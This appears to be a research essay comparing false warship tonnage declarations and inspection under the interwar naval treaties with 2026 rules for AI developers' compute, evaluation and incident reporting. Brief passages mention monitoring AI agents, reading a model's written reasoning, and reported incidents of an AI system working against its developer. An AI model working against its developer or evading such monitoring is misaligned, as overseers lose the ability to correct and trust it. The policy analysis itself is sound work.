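Escalation also caused trouble among the treaty powers. American officials disagreed about whether to consult anyone. *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)* records that the navy wanted to act alone and keep complete freedom, while the diplomat Norman Davis favoured acting together with Britain. In April the French argued that without a new upper limit, continental navies would start building bigger ships. The delay embarrassed the British, because their agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union obliged them to announce a definite programme. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* reports that the British thought even a high limit better than none. Hull had wanted no limit. The governments settled on 45,000 tons, higher than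 Britain wanted.

Japan might have avoided some of this by lying. When its ambassador in London asked which assurances would make escalation unnecessary, the Foreign Office suggested that Japan declare it was not building or planning ships beyond the treaty limits, give its maximum tonnages and gun calibres, and promise to warn of any change. The figures could be kept from the public, and nobody proposed an inspection. Germany had been sending similar false assurances since 1935, and Britain was still signing agreements with it. False assurances from Japan might not have worked, because the British were inclined to escalate anyway and talk during the three months' notice, but they would have removed Britain's stated reason for acting.

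The inference from Japan's silence was correct. Japan was building Yamato, which was far larger than the reports suggested. The same reasoning failed badly in another of Koch and colleagues' cases. Before the 2003 invasion, Iraq would not account fully for its banned weapons, and the American and British governments took this as support for their belief that it still had large stocks. Iraq had destroyed nearly all of them, most soon after the 1991 war. A refusal to declare is weak evidence of what a state has. It can justify an attack far less easily than a precaution that would be reasonable even if the suspicion were wrong, such as designing a larger battleship.

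### Iklé's question

In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé published an article in *Foreign Affairs* called "After Detection—What?" He thought the debate about banning nuclear tests focused too much on catching violators. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his central claim that even a high risk of detection will not deter a state that expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

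A year earlier, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé 1960) had divided the possible reactions to a violation into world opinion, political measures by the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go further. Iklé expected little from world opinion because people soon forget. He thought political and economic sanctions would be hard to sustain and would affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones.

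His sharpest point concerned restoring the military balance. Suppose that a violator gains *g* if nobody responds. Let *p* be the chance of detection, *r* the chance that the injured state then responds, and *c* the loss that the response inflicts beyond cancelling the gain. On average, cheating is worthwhile unless

p × r × (g + c) > g.

The formula is a simplification and not Iklé's own, but it shows why he distrusted restoration. He described the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If the injured state merely cancels the gain, *c* is zero and the condition can never hold, because a violator who is certain to be caught still breaks even.

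The formula also shows why better detection can achieve so little. If detection is 90 per cent likely but a response only 10 per cent likely, the extra loss has to be about ten times the gain to deter cheating. Making detection certain reduces that to nine times, while raising the chance of a response to 50 per cent, with detection still at 90 per cent, reduces it to about 1.2 times. The injured state must therefore convince others in advance that it will respond, and Iklé warned that this takes a "double sacrifice" of spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race.

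Versailles is the best test of Iklé's argument, because the Allies' willingness to act changed while their inspectors were still in Germany. Germany gave way in 1920 and 1921, when it feared occupation. It became bolder as that fear faded, and research on banned weapons sped up after the inspectors left. Other things also changed, including the German economy, and the inspections themselves ended, but the sequence fits his argument well. The Allies' threats may also have done harm later, since Koch and colleagues suspect that they fed German resentment of the treaty.

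Gorizia fits too, but it is weaker evidence. Britain discovered the breach, and Italy suffered no consequences. Showing that deterrence failed would require knowing what Italy expected when it designed the ship in the late 1920s. Its designers may have assumed that nobody would find out.

Germany's battleships complicate the argument because German officials did care how Britain might respond. They wanted to avoid blame for an arms race, but their concern led them to lie more carefully, by calculating false draughts, rather than build smaller ships. When a declaration is easy to falsify, a stronger expected response can encourage concealment as well as compliance.

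In 1938 Britain and the United States did respond, and Japan kept building. This fits Iklé's prediction that merely restorative measures would have a limited effect. Permission to build larger ships let the two countries catch up but left Japan no worse off than if there had never been a treaty. Japan was also outside the treaty and pursuing an empire, so it was much closer to his adventurous violator than to his cautious one.

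### When silence made sense

Iklé's argument is consistent with leaving some breaches unpunished. Enforcement has to do more good than harm, and in the case of Gorizia it probably wouldn't have. The excess was small, the ships were finished, the limit was about to expire, and Britain wanted Italy's signature on a treaty with much better reporting. Italy did sign in December 1938, although nobody can show that Britain's silence contributed to this.

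The case for restraint towards Germany was reasonable in 1937, when Britain had a suspicion but no proof and the agreement was still producing useful information. Some British officials valued the treaty system even at the end. In late August 1939, days before the war, the Admiralty considered whether any of it could be saved and concluded that the only practical course was to denounce the treaties completely.

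But a government can keep a doubt out of its diplomacy and still act on it privately. The Admiralty could have asked for another calculation, looked for a better source, or planned for a ship heavier than the declared one, all without endangering the agreement with Germany. Yet it largely accepted the German figures. Its restraint in public was defensible, but using the false figures for planning was much harder to justify.

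## How much did the cheating matter, and would inspection have prevented it?

The false declarations hardly changed the balance between the navies, and there is no good evidence that they decided a battle. Inspectors with access to the ships would probably have caught most of those that were overweight. It is harder to say whether the prospect of inspection would have stopped governments from building overweight ships, because the interwar powers mainly inspected countries they already expected to cheat.

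### Hidden tons and scrapped tons

In 1922 the three largest naval powers gave up far more tonnage than anyone later hid. The arms control analyst Michael Krepon, in his 2012 Arms Control Wonk post *Naval Treaties*, puts the capital ships they agreed to forgo at 771,000 tons for the United States, 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan. In *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (2023), Maurer and Maurer count 66 ships scrapped or cancelled.

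| | Long tons |
|---|---|
| Capital ships that the three powers gave up in 1922 | 1,777,000 |
| Excess on four German battleships | 24,000 |
| Excess on 12 Japanese cruisers (Myōkō, Takao and Mogami classes) | 22,000 |
| Excess on three Italian battleships | 15,000 |
| Excess on six Italian cruisers | 7,000 |
| Excess on two American carriers | 6,000 |

The excesses add up to about 74,000 tons, or 4 per cent of what the powers gave up. This is a rough total of each ship's weight above its declared figure, or above the limit if its owner declared nothing. It leaves out some ships, such as Germany's heavy cruisers, but even twice the total would be less than a tenth of what the powers gave up.

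The comparison slightly overstates the treaty's effect, because many of the scrapped ships were obsolete and others existed only as plans. But the treaties also prevented a good deal of future building. John H. Maurer's essay in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994) cites an Admiralty projection of the fleets without an agreement. By 1928 Britain would have finished 13 new capital ships, the United States would have had 24 modern ones, and Japan would have completed a programme of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. Instead, Japan finished no new battleships during the 15-year building pause.

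Legal choices also affected the balance more than cheating did. Jon Hoffman, a Marine Corps officer who taught history at the U.S. Naval Academy, pointed out in 1991 that the United States was more than 50,000 tons short of its carrier limit in 1936. That shortfall was over twice the combined excess tonnage of all 12 Japanese cruisers. By 1927 Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction and 72 postwar destroyers, while the United States had 155,000 tons and 12 destroyers. The Washington treaty did not limit the number of these ships, so Japan could build them without declaring false figures.

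Hoffman also argued that Japan gained no extra ships by understating tonnages. This is not quite right for the four Mogamis, because their low declared tonnage left room for about one more cruiser under Japan's 1930 total.

### Did the extra weight win battles?

Hoffman found no sign that Japan's oversized cruisers affected the outcome of any battle. He attributed Japan's early night victories around Guadalcanal in 1942 to better tactics, training and weapons. Aircraft decided most other battles, and the Americans won nearly all the later surface actions. He concluded that treaty violations "simply played no significant role" in the outcome of the war.

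Hoffman was writing a short magazine article in favour of naval arms control, and he made mistakes. He wrote, for example, that Yamato and its sister ship never fired on an Allied warship, but Yamato did so off Samar in October 1944. He also treated weapons and ship size as more separate than they were. The Myōkōs were overweight partly because they carried ten 8-inch guns, so some of Japan's advantage in weapons did depend on the extra tons. But this is far from proof that a lighter cruiser with eight guns would have lost the same battles.

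The European ships give no better example of cheating that mattered. Three of Italy's four Zara-class cruisers were lost at the Battle of Cape Matapan in March 1941. British battleships wrecked Zara and Fiume at short range with 15-inch shells, against which the cruisers' illegally thick armour was little help. Bismarck sank the British battlecruiser Hood that May with eight 15-inch guns, a size the treaty allowed. France had designed Richelieu to carry the same number within the 35,000-ton limit. Bismarck itself sank three days later, though its extra weight may have kept it afloat a little longer under fire.

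Costlow (2022) sharply criticizes the Washington treaty in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* and would have had good reason to mention any battle won by cheating, but none of the five lessons is about false tonnage.

Germany's secret submarine work is more likely to have mattered, because it put 12 submarines in service by October 1935. But Britain had accepted German submarines by then, and the war was four years away, so even without it, an open programme starting in 1935 might have made up much of the lost time.

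Burns and Urquidi, in their study for the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, similarly thought that as late as 1930 the Versailles breaches as a whole had hardly affected the security of the former Allies, who knew about most of them. When Germany began rearming on a large scale in the mid-1930s, the balance of power shifted gradually. Their assessment may understate the value of the experience German designers had gained, which would not show up in a count of weapons.

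### What historians argue about instead

Historians of the naval treaties have mostly argued about the effects of obeying them. Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2010, thought historians broadly agreed that the treaties had improved international relations and saved money but had not ended naval competition, and that they had depended on favourable politics. Historians still disagree about how much credit or blame the treaties deserve.

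One group judges the treaties by their limited aims. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of *Warships After Washington*, the naval historian John Jordan does not think the 1922 treaty was disastrous for any of its signatories. It set a stable ratio between the fleets and so avoided an arms race. Another review of the book, the Libertarian Institute's *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy*, praises the treaty for having a specific goal, rules for measuring it and a time limit. Of these, governments found the measurement rules easiest to abuse. Hone (1979), in *The Effectiveness of the "Washington Treaty" Navy*, says the aim was to let each power defend itself but make it too risky to try for outright victory. O'Brien (2017), in *The Washington Treaty era, 1919–1936*, calls the treaties "useful, if limited, exercises in arms restraint".

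Maurer makes the bigger claim that the Washington Conference prevented something like a cold war between Britain and the United States. Bruce Berkowitz, an arms control analyst, had suggested the treaty may have been irrelevant, because voters would not have paid for the battleships anyway. Maurer replies that nobody at the time could count on this. The American navy wanted to finish its building programme under any agreement, and by early 1921 the British government had reluctantly decided to build in response. These plans are good evidence of the governments' intentions, but weaker evidence that legislatures would have funded the ships. By Hoffman's account, the U.S. Congress was already slowing construction and cutting the navy's budget before the conference met.

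A second group stresses the politics around the treaties. According to Ernest May's foreword to Goldstein and Maurer, Robert Kaufman was among the political scientists who used the Washington treaty as a warning during the Cold War. They distrusted agreements that lacked lasting public support, or that counted on public opinion to restrain a government that could ignore it. Goldman's *Sunken Treaties* distinguishes arms control that also tries to settle political conflicts from arms control that only sets technical limits. The 1922 treaty was part of a wider settlement that included agreements on China and the Pacific and a ban on new fortifications there. The 1936 treaty mostly limited the size of ships and guns, and Japan did not sign it.

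Maurer largely agrees with this group about the 1930s. He argues that arms control cannot exist "in a political vacuum", and that Britain and the United States should have treated the system's collapse as a signal to rearm. On this view, better compliance with the tonnage rules would not have saved the treaties. Japan left because it wanted a bigger fleet and an empire in China, and said so openly.

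The harshest critics think the treaties did harm even when states obeyed them. The American naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison blamed them for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenceless. In the 1970s Hedley Bull, a political scientist at Oxford, noted that limits on battleships had encouraged work on carriers and submarines. Costlow similarly notes that Japan developed cruisers as substitutes for the battleships it could not build. Krepon goes too far in calling the battleship pause a "fiction" because of this substitution. Navies did stop building battleships, and Maurer points out that a race in cruisers was much cheaper and less provocative than one in battleships.

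Costlow's more serious charge is that the treaties weakened the states that obeyed them. In this account, the treaties led Congress and Parliament to expect further limits, so they hesitated to pay for ships they might soon have to scrap. Britain and the United States therefore rearmed late. In September 1941 a Japanese government paper warned that the American navy would overtake Japan's after the following autumn, which gave Japan a reason to attack before then.

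Henry Stimson, who had led the American delegation in London in 1930, rejected this argument. Krepon quotes him as saying that "not the treaty, but Congress and the President", with public support, had prevented the building. The figures mostly support him. In 1936 the United States did not plan to reach its permitted strength until 1942, and a treaty limit cannot explain why a navy stays well below it. Costlow can answer that expectations of future treaties still held Congress back, but Costlow also argues that arms control usually ratifies decisions governments have already made. If so, the American reluctance to build came before the treaty and would probably have continued without it.

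### Why the most inspected treaty had the most violations

During the early Cold War, opponents of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, cited the naval treaties as proof that agreements needed strict enforcement. But when Burns and Urquidi compared more than a dozen interwar agreements in 1968, they found no meaningful relationship between supervision and compliance. If anything, compliance was worse where supervision was stronger. Versailles had the most powerful inspectors and by far the most violations. The agreements that demilitarised Spitsbergen and parts of the border between Finland and Soviet Russia had no inspectors, and Burns and Urquidi found no violations of either.

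They thought compliance depended mainly on how a treaty had come about. States broke terms that others had imposed on them and mostly kept terms they had negotiated.

Comparing Versailles with the naval treaties tends to make inspection look less effective than it is, because hostility between the parties helped to produce both the inspections and the violations. The victors inspected Germany because they had just fought it and expected it to resist disarmament. They were on better terms with each other and did not want foreign officers in their own dockyards, so they did not inspect each other.

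Burns and Urquidi saw part of this and did not claim that inspection caused cheating. But their evidence also could not show that inspection made no difference. To show that, they would have needed to compare otherwise similar treaties with and without inspectors.

Germany comes closest to such a test, because Versailles still bound it after the last control commission closed in January 1927. Weapons research then sped up, which suggests that the inspectors had been holding it back, although the threat of occupation was fading too. Inspection did not stop the submarine designers, who moved to The Hague, though the move may have made their work slower and more expensive.

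There is also a problem with counting violations, because inspectors find them:

known violations = actual violations × share discovered.

Suppose states break each of two treaties ten times. Inspectors discover nine of the breaches of the first treaty, and outsiders discover two of the breaches of the second, which has no inspectors. A historian who knew only about the discovered breaches would think the uninspected treaty had worked much better.

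A treaty without inspectors can look well kept for decades. This seems to have misled Burns and Urquidi, who judged that the signatories had honoured the naval treaties and dismissed the charge about German battleships. Germany did build oversized ships, and three of the five powers that signed the Washington treaty also built ships over its size limits. The Italian cruiser Gorizia had entered service 37 years before their study appeared, and British officials had known for 32 years that it was too heavy.

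Burns and Urquidi's distinction between imposed and negotiated treaties is still useful. Germany evaded large parts of the Versailles treaty, which was imposed on it. Under the negotiated naval treaties, the powers scrapped ships, kept the building pause and mostly cheated by building ships 10 to 20 per cent overweight. Governments were probably more willing to keep terms they had negotiated.

But the naval powers also obeyed the rules that outsiders could check by looking. A foreign attaché could see whether a battleship had been scrapped or a slipway was empty. The weight of a finished ship was much harder to judge, and most of the cheating was on weight. Cost explains part of this pattern, since building a secret battleship costs far more than adding a few thousand tons to a declared one. Even so, the pattern suggests that the risk of discovery influenced what governments dared to do.

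### What inspectors could have done

A naval inspector's main tool would have been the dry dock. British officials discovered that Gorizia was too heavy after a single unplanned docking. An inspector who could measure every new ship and check its tanks would not have had to rely on the declared draught, and an excess of 15 or 20 per cent would have been hard to explain away. The 3 per cent excess on the Trento class might still have passed, because the treaty left some of the weights open to argument.

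Inspecting a battleship in dry dock could have revealed that it was oversized, but too late to prevent it. By then its owner had spent years and a great deal of money on it, and other governments would have faced the same poor choice of remedies as before. To prevent the excess, inspectors would have needed to see the drawings before construction began. Germany could then have kept to the limit, refused to admit the inspectors or left the agreement. Japan's Myōkō-class cruisers might have come out overweight anyway, because their designers do not seem to have planned the excess.

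The negotiators seem never to have considered such intrusive terms, and the powers might also have refused to sign a treaty that included them. Without a signed treaty, they would not have had to scrap any battleships.

### The nuclear record

Later governments did accept inspection of some of their most sensitive weapons. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviews the results for three kinds of agreement:

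| Agreements | How verification works | Strongest widely used version |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons | States declare their nuclear material, and international inspectors measure it and look for secret sites | Safeguards strengthened by an "Additional Protocol" |
| American and Soviet or Russian arms limits | Each side declares its weapons, and the other checks with satellites and visits | The INF, START and New START treaties |
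| Nuclear test bans | About 300 stations listen for explosions and sample the air | The International Monitoring System |

Baker found no known major failure in any of the strongest versions. They faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations, such as the development of a banned missile, and detected them all.

The older, weaker safeguards did worse. They concentrated on sites that a state had declared, so a government could admit inspectors to those and work somewhere else. Inspectors repeatedly missed secret facilities, although in every case the programme was discovered or ended before it produced a weapon. Iraq nearly built nuclear weapons while under inspection. Governments then greatly strengthened the system. Additional Protocols made it much easier for inspectors to visit suspect sites, and intelligence agencies gave them tips.

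"No known major failure" needs the same caution as Burns and Urquidi's 1968 verdict, since an undetected violation would not appear in the record. The number of known attempts is also small. States choose whether to accept an Additional Protocol, and those planning a secret weapon are less likely to accept. This selection may make inspection look more effective than it is, whereas selection at Versailles made it look less effective.

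The verdict on nuclear agreements still rests on much better evidence, because inspectors measured material and counted missiles, whereas almost nobody outside the navies concerned had measured the warships. Inspectors in Iraq missed secret nuclear work because their mandate centred on declared sites, which is a more specific lesson than any comparison between Versailles and the naval treaties can give.

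Baker also notes that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems replaced a weaker one. Inspectors began with research reactors before they covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union let inspectors visit intermediate-range missile sites before long-range ones. The naval treaties were developing in a similar way. The 1936 treaty required far more detailed reports than the 1922 one, but the war began before anyone took the next step of checking them.

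## What must AI developers report in 2026, and who checks it?

By December 2026, the European Union and California legally required developers of the largest AI models to report on them, and New York was about to do the same. These laws use a *compute threshold*, an amount of computing used in training above which legal duties begin. A developer that crosses it must report but can keep building, whereas the naval treaties capped the size of ships. Developers supply nearly all the figures, though the European Commission can test a model itself, a power that no interwar admiralty had over a foreign ship.

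### Compute, evaluations and loss

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. No instrument can read this number off a finished model, so the developer has to calculate it. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, accepts two main methods. One starts from the hardware:

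compute ≈ chips × seconds of training × peak operations per second per chip × share of that peak achieved.

Suppose that 10,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieve 40 per cent of that in practice. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach 10²⁵ after about 29 days. The other method starts from the model:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words that the model reads. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 9 × 10²⁴. The factor of six applies to designs that use every parameter for every token. The result depends on records that the builder holds, as standard displacement did.

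An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Some evaluations are sets of exam questions. Others are closer to experiments, such as the "threat simulation" described in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. Testers might ask novices to work through a harmless imitation of the steps in a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and measure how much more often those with help succeed.

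*Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, so lower is better. The tester gives the model a text it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next:

loss = − average of ln(probability of the correct token).

If the model always gives the correct token a probability of one half, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, in this case 2. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, calls loss an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be. Loss does not measure what the model learns in the second stage of training, when reinforcement learning teaches it to write code, solve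 science problems and act as an assistant.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act uses two thresholds. For the first, the Commission's guidelines treat a model as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. An earlier draft set this threshold at 10²² FLOP, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The developer of such a model must write technical documentation that includes the training compute, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. It must also give information to companies that build products on the model, and publish a summary of the training data.

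The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, meaning that it could do serious harm across the EU. Its developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that the duty to notify can begin in the planning phase, because large training runs take long planning and developers allocate the computing in advance. Another law firm's summary, Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), also says that notification may be due before training is complete. The 1936 naval treaty similarly required signatories to report a ship's particulars at least four months before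 laying the keel.

Developers make the initial classification themselves, by calculating their own compute and deciding whether it crosses the threshold. A developer that reports crossing it can still argue that the model poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

The total includes the main training run, fine-tuning and the compute used to generate artificial training data. If a developer makes a smaller model by distillation, which means training it to imitate a larger one, the larger model's compute counts too. Without that rule, a developer could train an enormous model, distil it and declare only the small amount of compute used for distillation.

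A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes legally responsible as a provider if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out the original figure and the original model carries systemic risk, it uses a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

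The Commission's guidelines allow an error of 30 per cent in the estimate, so a developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ in good faith may have used 1.17 × 10²⁵ and crossed the threshold. Bismarck was 19 to 22 per cent heavier than Germany declared, which is within this margin. The tolerance is reasonable for a quantity that varies by factors of ten between models, but it makes a small deliberate understatement hard to distinguish from an honest estimate.

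These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and models on sale before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model through direct access to it or its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, but the Act does not require it to check every declaration.

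Many developers have also signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. They promise to send the AI Office a risk report on each new model classed as posing systemic risk, and in most cases to let outside evaluators test the model.

### California, New York and the lapsed federal rule

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has begun to. That is ten times the European threshold, and it includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties fall on developers whose revenue, together with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must:

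- publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and review it every year
- publish a report when they release a new model above the threshold, with a summary of the risk assessments and of any part that outside evaluators played
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule
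- report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, and within 24 hours to a suitable authority if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury

Smaller developers above the compute threshold must report incidents too, and publish a shorter report with each release.

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the state can take action if it learns of one. But it does not require developers to report the compute figure that brings them under the law, or to undergo an audit. A stricter bill, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required an audit every year.

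The threshold may also miss more than the legislators expected. Kaplan disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were more capable than any before them. If California counts compute as Kaplan does, Anthropic would not owe a release report on those models, though as a large developer it still needs a framework. Those models could all still be above the EU's threshold. Outsiders had usually estimated higher figures, so before the disclosure they would probably have thought California's reporting requirement covered more of the models.

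New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same thresholds as SB 53, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million of revenue, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Developers will send these reports to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

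The US government had a reporting rule before either state did. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10²³. Companies also had to report who owned the model's parameters, how they protected them and how the model had performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power, which officials could have compared with the training figures. The department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

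### What developers report voluntarily

Since then the federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026 Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" on whether their systems behave as the designers intended. They also promised to try to stop their AI from breaking into other computer systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but named no members. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves".

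Two kinds of voluntary document predate the accord. A *safety framework* is a developer's published plan for dealing with serious risks. It lists dangerous capabilities and explains when the developer will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. A *system card* accompanies a new model and describes its evaluations and their results. California now requires the largest developers to have a safety framework, but they still write it themselves.

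Developers also decide for themselves whether they have met the thresholds in their own frameworks. Anthropic's framework has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it if it observes or expects its models' capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought it already had. Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, but was giving a personal opinion and had not seen the confidential evidence. They disagree mainly about timing, but a framework's safeguards depend on when the developer accepts that it has met the threshold.

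In September 2026 Anthropic began to publish a different sort of figure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers three things:

1. how much of the company's AI research AI itself performs
2. how well the company oversees the actions of its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own
3. how it divides its computing between different uses

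For the first, Anthropic distinguishes research in which AI collaborates with people from research that AI leads by making the more important decisions. Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, according to a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026). Anthropic wanted other developers to use the same methods. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

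Half a year earlier, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed 14 such measurements in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They suggested that developers publish some and send others to governments in confidence, perhaps combined into totals for the whole industry. Their candidates for confidential reporting included the distribution of compute, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which an AI system worked against its developer. The 1936 naval treaty made a similar compromise by keeping ships' particulars confidential at first. A confidential report can contain more than a public one, but fewer people can notice if it is wrong.

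Anthropic said it planned to give evaluators from several outside organisations access like its own risk staff's, so they could check safety practices and monitor the measurements. METR had already begun a narrower review in mid-August. Using about 11 weeks of internal data and staff interviews, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could publish its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. The review still went beyond usual practice. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most information about AI and its risks has come from the companies.

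### Pachocki's proposal for limits based on loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something closer to a naval limit. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning, and would then set the next limit. Pachocki did not specify the first limit, which he wanted an industry standard to define.

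Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, while acknowledging that they would show competitors where the company stood. The figures give the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, released in 2022, on text from OpenAI's codebase kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

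Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" when loss reached roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but did not know what they would be. Assuming natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2, which means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about one half. At the recent rate, loss crosses this range, a drop of 0.02, in about seven weeks, so two developers who measured it slightly differently could disagree by weeks or months about when either had reached a limit.

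Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. Davidmanheim (2026) raised this objection in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* on the day of the proposal. OpenAI staff answered that they had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was not hard. The adjustment probably is not hard, but the industry would first have to agree on it and on a shared text. The naval powers solved the same problem in 1922 by writing a common definition of displacement into the treaty.

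Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, linked the idea to the White House accord, in which the companies had promised to develop safety standards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects this and other reactions and calls on Anthropic and Google to publish their figures too. Anthropic published its figures on 4 December. Kaplan welcomed shared measures for slowing development but thought that using loss as the basis for a limit had three drawbacks, which any complete scheme would have to make up for.

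In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman preferred capping compute or requiring developers to wait before they use a new model. Around the start of December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says they include compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. These principles would give outsiders a legal role in checking what developers declare.

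### Declarations between states

No treaty limits training compute, and no state has to declare its largest training runs to another. The closest thing to an international reporting duty is in the Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024. Its parties must report how they have carried it out, but these reports cover laws and policies rather than models.

Several governments want more than this. In September 2026 Singapore proposed a United Nations framework convention on AI safety. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, thought it was too late to ask for a pause and wanted institutions that could set safeguards and standards (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). These might include common testing standards and a new international body (CNA, 2026, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*). A month later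 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong suggested a smaller step, an international pilot scheme for reporting serious AI incidents so that other countries could learn from them (AsiaOne, 2026, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*).

On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Britain has not yet said who would disclose what, or who would do the checking.

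Employees of the AI companies warned in an open statement that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The 1,386 signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. The Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reprinted the statement in a newsletter.

The table compares the naval reporting duties with the main AI laws and voluntary schemes.

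| | Measure | Timing | Audience | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington treaty (1922) | Standard displacement and dimensions of capital ships and carriers | "Promptly", for keel-laying and completion | The other signatories | None |
| Second London treaty (1936) | Fifteen particulars of each ship, and yearly building programmes | At least four months before keel-laying, and within a month of completion | The other parties, in confidence at first | None |
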